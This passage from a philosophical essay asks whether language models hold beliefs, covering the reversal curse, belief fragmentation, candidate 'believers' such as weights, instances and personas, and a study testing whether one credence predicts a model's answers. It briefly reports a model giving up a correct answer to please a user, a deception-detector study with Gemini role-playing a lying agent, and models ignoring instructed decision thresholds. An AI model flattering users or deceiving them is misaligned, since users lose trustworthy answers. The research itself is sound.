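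These results are now dated. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that more text alone would not remove the problem, because most facts are rare however much text there is. They trained models on each piece of text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones correctly. Twelve of the thirteen models in that study still did worse on reversed questions, but GPT-5's gap of about nine points is very different from near-total failure in one direction.

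*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also compared open questions with multiple-choice ones. When the correct answer was among the options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. The study concludes that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that models do have the association in both directions. Lucille's case shows the same difference between recalling Gretl's name and recognising it. But there may be a simpler explanation, because a model with an association in only one direction could also pass the multiple-choice test. If Tom Cruise is among the options, the model can retrieve his mother's name and check whether it matches the one in the question.

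### A table for GPT-4

The following table combines Elga and Rayo's work with that of Berglund and colleagues to describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023. It is an illustration, not a published analysis, since Elga and Rayo write about people and Berglund and colleagues don't use access tables.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Given Tom Cruise, asked for his mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is his mother | Published result |
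| Given Mary Lee Pfeiffer, asked for her son | Nothing relevant | Published result |
| Told in the prompt who Cruise's mother is, asked for her son | Tom Cruise is her son | Published for reversals in general |
| Given both names, asked whether they are mother and son | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother | Prediction |

The last row follows if GPT-4's success depends on whether the prompt contains the celebrity's name. GPT-4 can't recall Cruise from Pfeiffer's name alone, but given Cruise's name, it should be able to recall his mother's name and compare it with the one in the prompt. The multiple-choice results for later models fit this explanation, although they came from different questions.

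The table also applies to tasks other than quiz questions. Suppose a user asks GPT-4 to caption a photograph of "Tom Cruise and his mother" with both their names. The model will probably supply hers. If the user instead asks for a caption to a photograph of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son", the model will probably leave out his name or invent one. An interpreter who unconditionally attributes the belief that she is his mother would expect a correct caption both times, while one who withholds the belief because the model failed a quiz question has no reason to expect a correct caption either time.

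This is good evidence that the information available to a model can depend on the elicitation condition. But GPT-4 doesn't contradict itself by failing to name Pfeiffer's son, any more than Jack does by forgetting who lives in 23-H. To support the stronger claim that models have *conflicting* fragments, researchers would need a case more like the witness, in which a model confidently gives different answers in two conditions that they can describe in advance. The hypothetical model that changes its answer about the rivers whenever a question mentions Spain would be such a case if it existed.

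### Too many fragments

An access table can fit any behaviour if the interpreter may add a row whenever the subject does something unexpected. A model might affirm that the Tagus is longer when the question ends in "please", deny it when the question has nine words, and affirm it again on a second reading. The interpreter could give each prompt its own fragment, and every fragment would be consistent. Charity would then rule out nothing. Egan thinks some pattern of behaviour should make it wrong to interpret a subject as having beliefs, and calls the need for further constraints urgent.

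Elga and Rayo propose that the elicitation conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the table reasonably systematic. They suggest that one could add these two requirements to Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl and look for the table that best fits them all. Alternatively, one could treat the table as a theorist's tool and judge it by its usefulness, without claiming that anyone "really" has it.

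Requiring fewer fragments than prompts isn't enough. Suppose a model answers ten questions about the two rivers, each time affirming or denying that the Tagus is longer. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of answers. An interpreter with only two fragments can fit any of them by looking at the answers, then putting the affirmations in one fragment and the denials in the other.

The restriction has some force only if the interpreter chooses the dividing line first. Suppose the interpreter says in advance that the only thing that matters is whether a question mentions Spain, and some of the ten questions do. The model must then give the same answer to all the questions that mention Spain and the same answer to all the others. Only four of the 1,024 patterns fit. If the interpreter instead draws up a list of $m$ possible dividing lines and may pick whichever works best, at most

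$$2m + 2$$

patterns fit, since each line allows two patterns of its own besides the two in which all ten answers agree. With twenty lines on the list, this comes to 42 patterns, or about 4% of the total. Fragmentation therefore says something about a model when the number of fragments is small *and* the interpreter has fixed the candidate conditions in advance.

Interpreters often think of the right condition only after seeing the answers, as with the mention of Spain, so they have to test it on new prompts. If the pattern correctly predicts the answers to eight new questions, some mentioning Spain and some not, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model answering at random would match all eight predictions only once in 256 attempts. The evidence would be stronger still if the pattern held for a different kind of task, such as labelling a map of Spain. Researchers can also test,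 across many questions, whether adding a second hidden variable improves on the predictions of a single belief state.

Some information should also pass between the fragments. Both of Lewis's fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and he could eventually combine the rest of his beliefs. If nothing a model learnt in one condition ever affected it in another, it would be less clear why an interpreter should attribute both fragments to one believer, although Egan leaves open how separate a single subject's fragments can be. These applications of the objection to language models go beyond what Egan or Elga and Rayo propose.

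Egan mentions that some fragmentationists also hold that a person's fragments should correspond to something in the way the mind stores information. Researchers can check for this in language models by examining their internal representations. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences. These models could answer reversed questions, but under one of the training methods they scored zero when the name at the start of the sentence was never hidden, so they had learnt the reverse direction only through direct training on it. Inside the models, the representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. According to the study, this suggests that the models stored the two directions as separate entries instead of forming one concept that worked both ways.

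Whether such a model has a fragmented belief depends on which constraint one accepts. Someone who looks at storage will say that it has two fragments that happen to agree. Elga and Rayo would say that there is no fragmentation on this point, because their tables are neutral about the model's internal workings. They borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that their books arrive quickly, not whether the seller keeps them in a warehouse or prints them to order. An interpretationist has reason to agree, since the belief guides behaviour in the same way whichever question the user asks. The stored entries would matter if they could diverge, for instance if developers corrected the fact in one direction and the model kept giving the old answer in the other.

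### Merging fragments

A person's fragments can last for years, as Lewis's may have. A model's fragments could be at least as stable, because its weights normally stay fixed after training. If a version of a model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son today, it will probably fail tomorrow too, and for every user who words the question the same way.

People can also merge their fragments by thinking. Elga and Rayo represent this with a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion, Dr Watson. Moriarty arranges for Watson to be offered a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long logical formula is true. The formula is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. He works through it piece by piece, and at each step the piece he is attending to makes some further logical information obvious. In the model, this information then becomes available in every row of his table. If $O_c$ is what becomes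 obvious in condition $c$, his credences in every other condition $d$ change from $P_d(\cdot)$ to

$$P_d(\cdot \mid O_c).$$

By the end, every row gives the formula a probability of zero, and Watson declines the bet.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a counterpart to Watson's train of thought. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that this reasoning narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions. But *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reasoning helps a model work with information already in its context, and doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve a fact it learnt in the other direction.

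A plausible explanation for these findings is that reasoning lets a model search. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it might list some famous people and try to recall each one's mother. Once it has written "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the fact is in its context, and Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse facts given there. If this is right, reasoning should help much more when the question contains a clue, such as that the son is a film star, because the model has fewer people to check. Neither study tests this.

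The merger also lasts only as long as the text. Watson's table changes permanently, at least in Elga and Rayo's simplified model, which gives him a perfect memory. A language model starts the next conversation with the table it had before, unless the service has saved a note or the developers have trained it further. Lewis, by contrast, didn't have to work out the direction of Nassau Street again on every walk. O'Brien lists the ability to recover from a contradiction among Davidson's conditions for attributing one. A model that starts over this way does recover, but it has to do so again in each new conversation.

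Even a temporary merger can go well or badly. Egan thinks a person who discovers a contradiction should compare the evidence for the two beliefs and give up the one with less support. Suppose a user shows a model both of its answers about the rivers. If it replies that the Tagus is longer, but that the Ebro is the longest river entirely within Spain, its answer explains the conflict, somewhat as Lewis did. If it just endorses whichever answer the user quoted last, it has hardly brought the two fragments together, and the interpreter has learnt more about the model's tendency to agree than about its beliefs.

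Merging fragments isn't always an improvement, in people or in models. Egan argues that someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may be better off keeping those beliefs separate, so that they can't spread by inference to everything else. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented Justification*, defends the related view that the same evidence can justify a claim relative to one fragment but not another, and proposes precautions for anyone who keeps fragments apart. A language model, for example, learns from both astronomy textbooks and horoscopes. If it draws on the horoscopes only when a user asks what a horoscope would say, the separation does no harm, and a user who wanted to know where Mars will be tonight would be worse off if the model combined the two sources.

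## The case for assigning contradictions to different believers

When one traveller says that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro and another says that it isn't, one of them is wrong, but neither is inconsistent. An interpreter can treat a model's contradictory answers the same way, by attributing them to two different believers. This goes further than fragmentation. Lewis's fragments both belonged to Lewis, so he had an inconsistency to correct once he noticed that they conflicted over Nassau Street, whereas two strangers who disagree about a street may both be perfectly rational.

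### A new agent in each conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as ways of pursuing one goal. One could reply that the model is indeed unstable, but that each session with it produces a different agent. Suppose a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday. Tuesday's agent has no interest in poetry, but it wants to win at chess, and its moves make sense given that aim.

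This reply needs evidence that a single session is orderly enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. A later version didn't, but it asked for less as responder if it had already played the proposer. An agent that remembers the game would also be influenced by its earlier role, but these results are weak evidence of belief because earlier text affects everything a model outputs, sensible or not.

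Coding agents, which are models with access to files and software tools, make a stronger case. They divide a large task into parts, write code, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. An interpreter can explain hours of this work by attributing to the agent some beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open because the goals come from the user, the agents they describe start each session without memory, and training may produce a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The lack of memory matters least here, since a believer that exists for one session has no other sessions to remember. The patchwork matters more because it could cause conflicts within a session.

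The reply also changes the interpretation of Goldstein's casino, where a model gave incoherent odds across three separate conversations. If each conversation had its own believer, three bettors each made one bet that was fair by their own odds, and none of them accepted a Dutch book. Whoever funded the bets still lost 40 dollars, just as a company can lose money when three sensible employees trade without consulting one another.

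### Five candidates for the believer

Conversations are only one way of dividing up believers. There are at least five candidates:

- *The weights*: there is one believer for each version of a model, however many people are using it.
- *The instance*: there is one believer for each combination of a model and a conversation.
- *The thread*: there is one believer for each conversation, even if the service switches to another model partway through.
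- *The persona*: there is one believer for each stable character, such as the helpful assistant, wherever a given model takes it on.
- *The character portrayed*: the believer is the particular figure that takes shape in one conversation.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions a list of six candidates that includes a collective, a lineage, and a model together with the systems around it.

The weights are the least popular candidate for the believer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report Chalmers's objections that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies so widely between contexts that no single description fits it. They also report that Goldstein and Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), agree about the behaviour. As interpretationists, Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose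 behaviour an interpreter can predict by attributing fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They settle on instances, which they think have desires of the form "HHH+0", meaning that an instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues whatever goals the prompt gives it.

The believer is hard to identify with any piece of hardware, because one chip can work on many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that nobody is there throughout a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Passing on detailed notes doesn't turn the doctors into one person. Chalmers replies that an online shopping cart is still a single cart that a customer can fill and empty, even though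 several computers may maintain it in turn. An interpretationist has reason to side with Chalmers, because if one set of beliefs predicts what the chatbot will say throughout a conversation, it doesn't matter where the chips are.

Chalmers favours the thread, which he describes in the passage Congdon quotes as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which a person's office self and home self share a body but not their memories. If the office self likes the boss and the home self has never heard of the boss, viewers don't conclude that one person has muddled beliefs.

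Threads and instances differ only when a service changes models during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count this as one mind literally replacing another. In their example, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a second line to rhyme with it. Claude formed an internal representation of "rabbit" before starting the second line, and this guided the line towards its rhyme. If another model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". An interpretationist would care less about the lost representation than about whether the attributions made before the switch still worked. If the two models were similar, those attributions might work almost perfectly.

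The argument for treating personas as the believers is that they are more coherent than the other candidates. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, and it took eight and nineteen in the other two. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like the ordinary assistant to roles like ghosts and demons.

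Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored internal record of its earlier replies without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. So the persona depended partly on something not visible in the transcript. But they regard the evidence as preliminary. They can count the same persona as one mind across many conversations only if personas have natural boundaries, and roles may instead blend into one another.

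Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend treating the portrayed character as the believer. They think a character emerges between the user and the model as each builds a picture of the other, so it can survive a change of model. Similarly, in the novel *The Princess Bride*, several men take turns at being the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues as long as each successor can keep up the part.

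### One contradiction and five believers

The table uses the model's contradictory answers about the Tagus and the Ebro again and gives the result for each candidate in four situations. "Remains" means that a single believer gave both answers.

| Believer | Two conversations | One conversation | One conversation, new model between answers | One conversation, sudden new persona between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
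| Weights | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Instance | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Thread | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Persona | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Character portrayed | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

When the answers come from two conversations, the contradiction remains for the weights and for the persona, since the same helpful assistant gave both. Beckmann and Butlin also consider counting a separate persona in each conversation, which would remove the contradiction for the persona. The last column is less certain for characters. Keeling and Street think a new character may replace the old one after a sudden change, such as when a user tricks a model into dropping its usual restraints, but that a character can survive gradual drift.

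Personas are useful for conflicts about values. A persona that wants to be helpful and one that wants to dominate people can reasonably count as two believers. But personas are of little help with the contradiction about the rivers, because a patient and helpful assistant could hold either opinion about the Tagus.

Beckmann and Butlin accept that one persona could believe something in one conversation and its negation in another. In their example, two users credibly tell it incompatible things about a recent event. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference. This defence doesn't extend to the rivers example, where neither user gave the model any information about the rivers and only the wording of the question differed.

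The same fact causes trouble for anyone who divides believers by conversation. Just before the users type their questions, the two instances have the same weights and the same context. If the difference in wording causes the different answers, each instance would say yes to one question and no to the other. Each instance then has conflicting dispositions, so counting them as two believers doesn't remove the conflict. A defender could reply that an instance forms the belief by answering, as people sometimes do when a question has never occurred to them, and has it from then on. This is plausible if the instance sticks to its answer and uses it later in the conversation. But a belief formed by answering can't explain why the instance gave that answer.

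### Playing a part

An actor who plays Hamlet on Friday and Macbeth on Saturday can contradict Friday's lines without being inconsistent. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models role-play in a similar way, taking on whatever character suits the context. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one could take this account to mean that there are no believers at all, because the model is too unlike an agent and the characters are too short-lived. On that reading, contradictory answers come from different characters and don't express anyone's beliefs.

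An actor has beliefs separate from their character's, but people dispute whether a model does. Anthropic, which develops Claude, contrasts two pictures of the model. In one, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own purposes that wears the assistant as a mask. In the other, it is like an operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is like a person inside that simulation.

Keeling and Street consider a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst by attributing to her a desire for order at court. But he can predict it just as well by attributing to Roberta a desire to keep the game going and some beliefs about what the Queen is like. Thinking about Roberta also helps him when someone steps out of character. Attributing minds to the two characters as well as the two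 players would explain nothing more, so an interpretationist shouldn't attribute beliefs to the Queen.

Keeling and Street argue that nobody in a chatbot conversation is in Roberta's position. Several models may contribute to the conversation, and even a single model has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it simulates. The simplest successful interpretation therefore attributes the beliefs to the character. They make an exception for very thin roles. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model starts saying "Arr", the instruction explains this well enough without supposing that there is a pirate's mind.

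Some evidence suggests there may be something a little like Roberta. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that models easily read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. In one test of honesty, the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asked about a possible breach. Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and the steadiness of its voice, as a novelist would. When told after prompts from this test that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again. An interpreter who took the agent's assurances as expressing a belief or as a serious lie would have misunderstood the model.

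Smith and colleagues got a very different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence against this or used prompts that were nearly jailbreaks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so they conclude that the original prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. Dividing believers by conversation works very well here, because one instance had been told that it was Qwen and others hadn't. The principle of humanity also makes the mistake easy to understand, since a person who woke up with no memories, wearing a name badge, would probably think the name was theirs.

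These two cases can be hard to tell apart, and Smith and colleagues call models' beliefs "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs". Evidence from inside the models may help. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. If this holds up, a model that plays a role usually remains the same believer, while a deeper change of persona might produce a new one.

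Role play does not explain the river example well. Neither user asked the model to play a particular character, and both times it played an assistant who answers such questions correctly.

### A single believer who wants to please

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest a reply that needs only one believer. A model's answers may vary because it has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves that aim. Its contradictions would then be evidence of lying, and its beliefs could be consistent. This explanation fits the model that gave up the correct number of moons when a user objected, but not the conflicting answers about rivers, because neither user seemed to want a particular answer.

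The reply also makes the beliefs harder to find. Smith and colleagues note that we can often work out a subject's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. We are unsure of both a model's beliefs and its desires, and if it only converses, its speech is the only behaviour we can observe. An interpreter who decides that the speech is insincere needs other evidence, such as what the model does when given a task.

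### Contradictions within one conversation

No candidate in the table removes a contradiction that arises within one conversation while the model and persona stay the same. For example, the model says the museum is closed on Mondays and then buys tickets for a Monday. To attribute the purchase to a different believer, the interpreter would have to claim that one believer replaced another in the middle of an ordinary errand.

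Believers could always be divided more finely. Congdon suggests that if threads exist, each lasts for a single token. He expects that software could alternate between two companies' models with each token and still produce a coherent reply, though he hasn't tried it. A believer that lasted for one token would never contradict itself, but it also couldn't say when the museum is open and then act on it, so attributing a belief to it would predict almost nothing.

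Dividing a conversation between personas is more reasonable but also has a problem. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people usually regard him as one man who changed, partly because he kept his memories. After a change of persona, a model still has access to everything earlier in the conversation, so a new believer would be connected to the old one's thoughts from the start.

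An interpreter who accepts that the contradiction about the museum's hours lies within one believer needs another policy, such as attributing fewer beliefs or dividing the believer into fragments. Assigning contradictions to different believers can reduce the number of cases that need those policies, but it can't replace them.

### Why separate believers agree

If a thousand users each ask a model for the capital of France, they will all get the answer Paris. On the instance view, a thousand separate believers agree because they have the same weights, as pupils may agree because they learnt from the same textbook. But this explanation relies on the weights, which were supposed to be too incoherent to interpret.

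Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights might store lasting representations, while its internal activity during a conversation contains the ones currently in use. Only the second kind changes with what the user says, so perhaps only the representations in use are beliefs. Keeling and Street similarly hold that the weights contain potential minds, which become actual in a conversation. Another option is to apply the pattern of HHH+0 to beliefs. All instances would share a stock of beliefs, including the one about Paris, and each would add whatever it learnt from its own conversation.

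The beliefs that all instances share can't include both answers about the rivers without bringing the contradiction back. Yet all the instances may have the same contradiction. If every user who asks whether the Tagus is longer gets a yes, and every user who asks whether the Ebro is shorter gets a no, the pattern belongs to the model. An access table for the weights would predict this pattern, while an interpreter who assigned the answers to different believers would have no reason to expect it. Separate believers would be more plausible if instances gave different answers to identically worded questions and then kept to those answers. Researchers can measure how much of the variation lies between instances.

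### When charity cannot fail

If the interpreter may introduce a new believer whenever two answers conflict, no behaviour could count as inconsistent. The problem is worse than with fragments, which have to share some information, because two believers don't have to share any.

Treating each conversation as a separate believer, regardless of the answers, avoids this only if each believer gives more than one answer. In the example of the ten wordings, each believer would give only one, so any pattern of answers would be consistent and the results couldn't be evidence for or against anyone's rationality. Davidson's interpreter would also have less evidence about each believer than a single remark about a yawl provides.

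Suppose instead that the researcher holds $m$ conversations and asks about the same fact $k$ times in each. If the instance is the believer, its $k$ answers must agree with one another but can differ from those in other conversations. The proportion of possible patterns that are consistent is then

$$\frac{2^m}{2^{mk}} = 2^{-m(k-1)}.$$

A model that answered at random in ten conversations would be certain to pass if each contained one question, but would have a 1 in 1,024 chance if each contained two.

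Passing this test would still be modest evidence of belief, because the model's first answer is part of its input when it produces the second, and it may just repeat that answer. A better second question would leave out the first answer but require the model to use the same information. For example, after asking which river is longer, the researcher could ask the model to plan a trip along each river's full length at the same daily pace, and check which trip it gives more days.

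## Whether one belief state predicts a model's answers

The four responses to a model's contradictions lead to different predictions about its answers. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same patient's details in many separate conversations. In some, the researcher asks how likely the patient is to have kidney disease. In others, the researcher asks whether to screen the patient or offers a bet on the diagnosis. If the model has an ordinary belief about this patient, a single credence that the patient has the disease should predict all the answers fairly well.

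| Position | Reworded questions | The same decision in another framing |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | The answer to one wording is a poor guide to the answer to another | Stated probabilities barely predict choices |
| Fewer beliefs | Answers agree on some subjects and vary on others | Stated probabilities predict choices only where answers agree |
| Fragments | Answers agree within an elicitation condition but not always between conditions | Two hidden credences predict choices better than one |
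| Different believers | Answers agree more within a conversation than between conversations | Stated probabilities predict choices best when both come from one conversation |

The "no beliefs" row applies only to people who deny that models have beliefs on the grounds that they are inconsistent. Stoljar and Zhang's point about use and mention implies no prediction here.

### Sixteen questions about each case

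Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out a large test of this kind. They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease*: the model reads the profile of a real patient from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf*: the model reads the transcript of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one of them.
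- *Social science*: the model reads about a survey experiment with two conditions and judges whether condition A produced a higher average response than condition B.

They collected 16 outputs for each case. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices from five categories, such as a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions between two options, such as whether to screen the patient. One of the 13 decision prompts left the standard up to the model. The other 12 specified it, using three framings with four different stakes each.

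The framings match one another. For a given number $r$, the prompt says one of the following:

- *Threshold*: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least $t = 1/(r+1)$.
- *Bet*: accepting the bet gains $r$ points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise.
- *Costs of error*: failing to screen an ill patient is $r$ times as costly as screening a healthy one.

If the model's credence that the patient is ill is $p$, the bet has an expected gain of $pr - (1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is greater than $1/(r+1)$. Screening has an expected loss of $1-p$ and failing to screen has an expected loss of $pr$, so screening is the better choice above the same threshold.

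When $r = 2$, the threshold is one third. For a patient with a 40% chance of disease, the bet is worth $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points, and not screening has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for screening. The model should therefore say yes in all three framings. At 25%, the bet is worth $-0.25$ points, and the model should say no in all three. Smolin and Wilder also used $r = 4$, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

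### One number behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that for each case there is a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill or the player is a werewolf. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, but its average is $z$. For a decision between two options, the probability of a yes depends on $z$ as follows:

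$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z).$$

Here $a = 1$ means yes, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the model's choices depend on its credence. The model's threshold for the prompt is the value of $z$ at which yes and no are equally likely, which is where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$.

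For example, if $\alpha = 1.39$ and $\beta = 2$, the threshold is one third. The model answers yes 20% of the time when $z$ is 0.2 and 80% of the time when $z$ is 0.5. If $\alpha = 4.16$ and $\beta = 6$, the threshold is still one third, but the model answers yes about 2% and 98% of the time. The higher $\beta$ is, the closer the model comes to applying a strict rule.

On this account, a contradiction isn't always evidence against a single belief state. A model with a credence close to its threshold will answer yes about half the time, however steady the credence is. This might explain the contradictory answers about the Tagus and the Ebro. More yes-or-no answers wouldn't settle whether it does, but asking the model for a probability and offering it bets at various odds could help. If the model consistently put the probability at 95% but refused bets at generous odds, that would count against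 a single state.

Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each prompt and kept the rest for testing. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements.

### Strong models and weak ones

For the most capable models, the predictions had a *concordance* of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions rank correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability generally rose with capability.

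This counts against the view that language models are too inconsistent to have beliefs, at least for capable models in tasks like these. The weaker models' scores may help explain why the view seemed plausible. In 2021, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* concluded that the much smaller models of that time had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

The gap between strong and weak models may be larger than measured. Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which a model gave at least one answer they couldn't read automatically. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If unreadable answers tend to come from confused reasoning, dropping those cases made Llama look more coherent than it was.

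Goldstein argued that a next-word predictor can fail whenever it spreads its probability over several answers. Smolin and Wilder treat that spread as noise around $z$, and for capable models the noise was small enough to leave a clear pattern. But every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so it could work out a similar probability each time. A model that must answer with a single token can't work out the probability this way.

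### Averages and individual cases

These scores are averages over many cases, so they don't show which beliefs an interpreter should leave out. A model might score well even if it has a steady credence about 90 patients and none about the other ten. An interpreter who wants to attribute fewer beliefs could calculate, for each patient, how probable the model's 16 answers are under the best value of $z$, and not attribute a belief about that patient if the answers are very improbable.

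Asking each question several times would also help show whether a model's errors are consistent. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it fails the same questions every time, it will still score about 95% when a question counts as correct only if every try is right. If its score drops to 80%, it must be answering a fair number of questions correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. The interpreter could then decline to attribute beliefs on those questions and still attribute the rest.

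### Testing for a second credence

If a model has one credence that guides its statements and another that guides its choices, as the fragmentation view suggests, then two hidden numbers should predict its answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with two numbers for each case, for every combination of model and domain. The stated probability depended on one number, while the decisions could depend on both. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

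This is good evidence against a general split between what these models say and what they do in such tasks, but it doesn't rule out every kind of fragmentation. Suppose the fragment that guides a model's bets is always somewhat more pessimistic than the one that guides its other answers. In the analysis, this would appear as a higher threshold for bets, and we couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the model has a different belief when it bets or a greater dislike of betting.

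The test also can't detect fragments that depend on how the case is described, because all 16 prompts contain the same description. In the rivers example, the model's answer changed when the question mentioned Spain. To look for a similar pattern, the researchers would have to reword the patient's profile without changing the medical facts and check whether the same value of $z$ still predicted the answers.

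### Different believers in different conversations

If each conversation has its own believer, answers that share earlier text should resemble one another more than answers that don't. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, then sampled five probability estimates from each piece.

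The shared reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation among the answers to a single case. This share would have been close to zero if the reasoning had made no difference, and one if it had completely determined the answer. Some differences between answers therefore came from lines of thought that had led to different conclusions, rather than from momentary noise.

A model's answers also helped to predict its answers after a different piece of reasoning about the same case, though usually less well than they predicted answers after the same reasoning. Instances of the same model therefore tend to have similar beliefs, as one would expect if those beliefs come partly from the weights. This supports the previous section's suggestion that instances share some beliefs and that each adds its own. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) similarly proposes that a model is a mixture of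 views, each with its own probability, instead of having a single coherent view.

The figure of one half covers only the variation among answers to the *same* case. If a model's estimates for one patient all fall between 18% and 22%, the reasoning could explain half of that variation without changing any decision. The reasoning is also part of the input for the final question, so the answer may only summarise it. The researchers reduced this problem by not telling the model to commit to a number while reasoning.

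### How much charity the method contains

Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't use the truth presumption, because it doesn't require a model to be right about anything. A model could give every healthy patient a high probability of disease and every ill patient a low one, and still get a perfect score if its choices matched those probabilities.

It does use the coherence presumption, because it assumes that a model is more likely to choose yes the more strongly it believes the patient is ill. It also estimates a separate threshold for each prompt, which lets an interpreter be very charitable. Suppose a model screens everyone whose risk it puts above 30%, whatever the prompt says. If the prompt tells it to screen anyone with a risk of at least 5%, it still turns away a patient whose risk it puts at 20%. This plainly disobeys the instruction, but the estimated threshold for that prompt will be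 30%, and $z$ will predict every choice. The interpreter keeps the belief coherent by attributing an unusual standard to the model, much as Davidson made his companion's belief about the boat true by attributing an unusual use of "yawl".

Interpreting some models seems to require this charity. Smolin and Wilder compared the estimated thresholds with the instructed ones for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. The weaker models used different thresholds in different framings, often a higher one for bets, which might reflect risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models can have degrees of belief that don't take the form of probabilities. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate study in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of the user's.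 A model can therefore fail to follow an instruction about stakes even if there is nothing wrong with its belief.

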